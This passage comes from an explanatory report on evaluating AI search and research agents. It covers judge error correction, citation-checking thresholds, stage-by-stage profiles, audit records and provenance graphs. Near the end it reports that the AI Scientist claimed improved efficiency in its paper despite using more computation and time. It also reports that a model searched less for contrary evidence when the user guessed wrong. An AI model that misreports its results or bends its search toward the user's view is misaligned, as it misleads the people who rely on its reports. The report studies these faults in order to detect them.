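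The correction becomes unstable when $c - f$ is small. For the smallest judge in Yu and colleagues' study, this difference is only about 0.2, so a one-point error in the measured false alarm rate would change the corrected rate by about four points.

Correcting for a judge's errors can even make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but Mistral Large's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' grades with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, so a single pair of error rates couldn't fit both models. A method that used human labels specific to each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 15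 points, three times the true one. Answers from two search products can differ in length, tone and citation style, so an evaluator who compares the products should have people label answers from both.

### Limiting how many bad citations slip through

A judge's error rates can also change from one set of documents to another. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The checkers flagged between about 3% and about 18% of the citations as unsupported. Three of the checkers agreed well on which citations were supported but poorly on which to flag. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%.

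The strictest checker rejected 75% of the supported claims in a human-labelled dataset, yet it flagged at most about 18% of the citations in the AI-written answers. It must therefore have made far fewer false alarms on those answers. Putting its error rates from the labelled dataset into the correction formula would give a negative number of unsupported citations.

Goo and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, doesn't estimate the true rate. It sets a limit on the share of unsupported citations that slip past a check. A checker gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. The evaluator collects $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position $k$ as the threshold:

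$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations that the evaluator is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and $\alpha$ at 10%, $k$ is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so it has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. The system flags every citation that does so for a person to check.

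This method works only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones. The researchers first set the threshold using passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to recognise as wrong. A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations then caught only 37% of a harder set, in which the passages were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Setting the threshold again with harder examples restores the guarantee, but leaves people more citations to review. A hospital using this method would need to label some of its own agent's citations.

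The guarantee also covers only the citations that an answer contains, so the method has nothing to catch in the falls answer.

### Scoring the falls answer stage by stage

With the agent's logs and the full candidate pool, an evaluator can score each stage of the falls example separately:

| Stage | Favourable trials | Contrary trials |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaced, out of those in the pool | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
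| Opened, out of those surfaced | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Cited, out of those opened | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Citation supports its sentence | 3 of 3 (100%) | None to check |

The last row is perfect, but contrary trials did worse at every earlier stage. A single score can easily hide this. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied averages four measures: citation precision, citation recall, the share of paragraphs that are relevant, and the share of expected points that the answer covers. The falls answer would get full marks on the first three. If the benchmark expected four points and the answer missed only the one the user most needed to know, that the trials disagree, it would score 75% for coverage and 94% overall.

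A profile, which reports each stage separately, avoids this problem and helps a developer decide what to fix. Critics usually object that buyers want one number and that a company could advertise only its best score. An evaluator can largely deal with this by choosing the measures and a minimum score for each before the test. A system that falls below the minimum for opening contrary sources then fails, however good its citations are.

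A profile of one run is still weak evidence. If the agent had opened five of the twenty trials at random, it would have had a 31% chance of opening no more than one contrary trial. But if it averaged one contrary trial for every five it opened, over 50 questions with similar pools, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The evaluator would then have to check that the contrary trials were as good as the others, since an agent should open fewer of them if they are worse.

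### What an evaluator should record

Someone who reads the results later can't interpret a profile without knowing how the evaluator produced it. A useful record would include:

- **The candidate pool.** Which documents were available, who chose them, and who decided which side each one supports and how good it is.
- **The search.** Every query, the results that came back, the pages the agent opened, and the text that actually reached the model that wrote the answer.
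- **Reasons for discounting.** Any reason the system gave for setting a source aside, whether it told the user, and whether it applied the same reason to sources on the other side.
- **Influence tests.** What the evaluator removed or changed, what replaced it, how many times the test ran, and how large a change would have been right.
- **The judge.** Its name and prompt, the share of faults it catches, its false alarm rate, and how many human labels these figures rest on.
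- **The stakes.** What a wrong answer could cost, since this determines how many missed faults are acceptable.
- **The system.** The exact model, its instructions and search tool, the limits on its searches, and the date.

In a checklist for results from LLM judges, Fiedler also says that evaluators should state whether a figure is raw or corrected and which kinds of uncertainty its margin of error includes. If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

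The date and settings matter because companies change their products without changing the name. If an auditor records only "ChatGPT", readers can't know which model answered or how much it could search. Stakes are easy to leave out because they don't affect the score, but a 5% rate of missed contrary evidence might be fine for restaurant recommendations and unacceptable for drug doses.

### Building the record into the system

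Outside evaluators often can't collect this information because the system never stored it. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, the February 2026 proposal for linking every key claim to its evidence, would have research agents record it as they work, in a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link shows whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and supporting links also have a strength between 0 and 1.

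The proposal defines four measures of how easy a report is to check:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- **Soundness** is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

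The third is the most relevant to contrary evidence. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of conflicting pairs of sources and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of those that the report discloses, then

$$\text{CTran} = \frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}$$

Suppose the falls agent's graph contains the five trials it opened. Each of the four favourable trials conflicts with the contrary one, making four conflicting pairs. The answer mentions none of these conflicts, so it scores 0 out of 4, even though coverage and soundness are perfect. But if the graph contains only the three cited trials, there are no conflicts to report and the measure is 0 divided by 0. An agent that never opened a contrary trial would also avoid a low score, as it does with ConflictScore. The measure therefore works only if the graph includes everything the agent retrieved, and even then it can't replace a candidate pool.

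The proposal illustrates the need for such a record with the AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes papers about them. In one case, it tried to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but the paper still claimed improved efficiency because accuracy had gone up. Outside evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to find this out. A graph linking the claim to the computation and time figures would probably have let them spot the contradiction quickly.

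The proposal responds to four objections, including that graphs take too many resources to maintain and that checking claims during writing will slow the agent down. Its response to the first is that other graph-based systems have reduced their overhead and that automated checks take milliseconds per claim. Its response to the second is that cleaning up after a bad report takes longer. These responses are plausible, but the proposal includes only a worked example and no measurements from a working research agent, so the actual overhead is unknown.

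A third objection is that ordinary logs are enough. The reply, correctly, is that logs record what an agent did but not why. However, a graph only partly solves this. If the model writes the reasoning steps into the graph, an evaluator would still have to test them, as with any reasons a model gives. An automatic checker also determines the strength of each link, with all the problems that Goo and colleagues found.

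The last objection is that better models will make all this unnecessary. The proposal's reply is that people need to know which sources support a claim even when the claim is correct. This seems like the strongest of the four replies, because a doctor can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one just by knowing the model is good.

### Reliability, conduct and design

To judge a system's reliability, an evaluator needs to know how often the system is right on the kinds of question its users ask. Tests with known answers help if their mix of questions and documents is realistic. The test that gave GPT-5 a single harmful health page shows how the model handles such a page, but its reliability in ordinary use also depends on how often its searches return only harmful pages.

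Logs and influence tests are better evidence of conduct. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, opened contrary documents far less often when the user guessed wrong. That is a fault in how it searched, whether or not a particular answer was right. The investment models showed another fault in conduct, since they could report a risk but hardly reacted to it. Citation scores are also evidence of conduct, but only of how the system presented the sources it chose to cite.

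A judgement about the provider needs a comparison that changes something the provider controls. One example is the instruction to look for contrary evidence, which made GPT-5.6 Sol much more accurate. A result like this shows that a provider had other options, which matters when deciding whether it should answer for the fault, but it doesn't show that the provider was careless. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate, so a provider could reasonably want to test it on real searches first. It would be harder to excuse a provider that had run that test, found that the instruction worked, and left it out.
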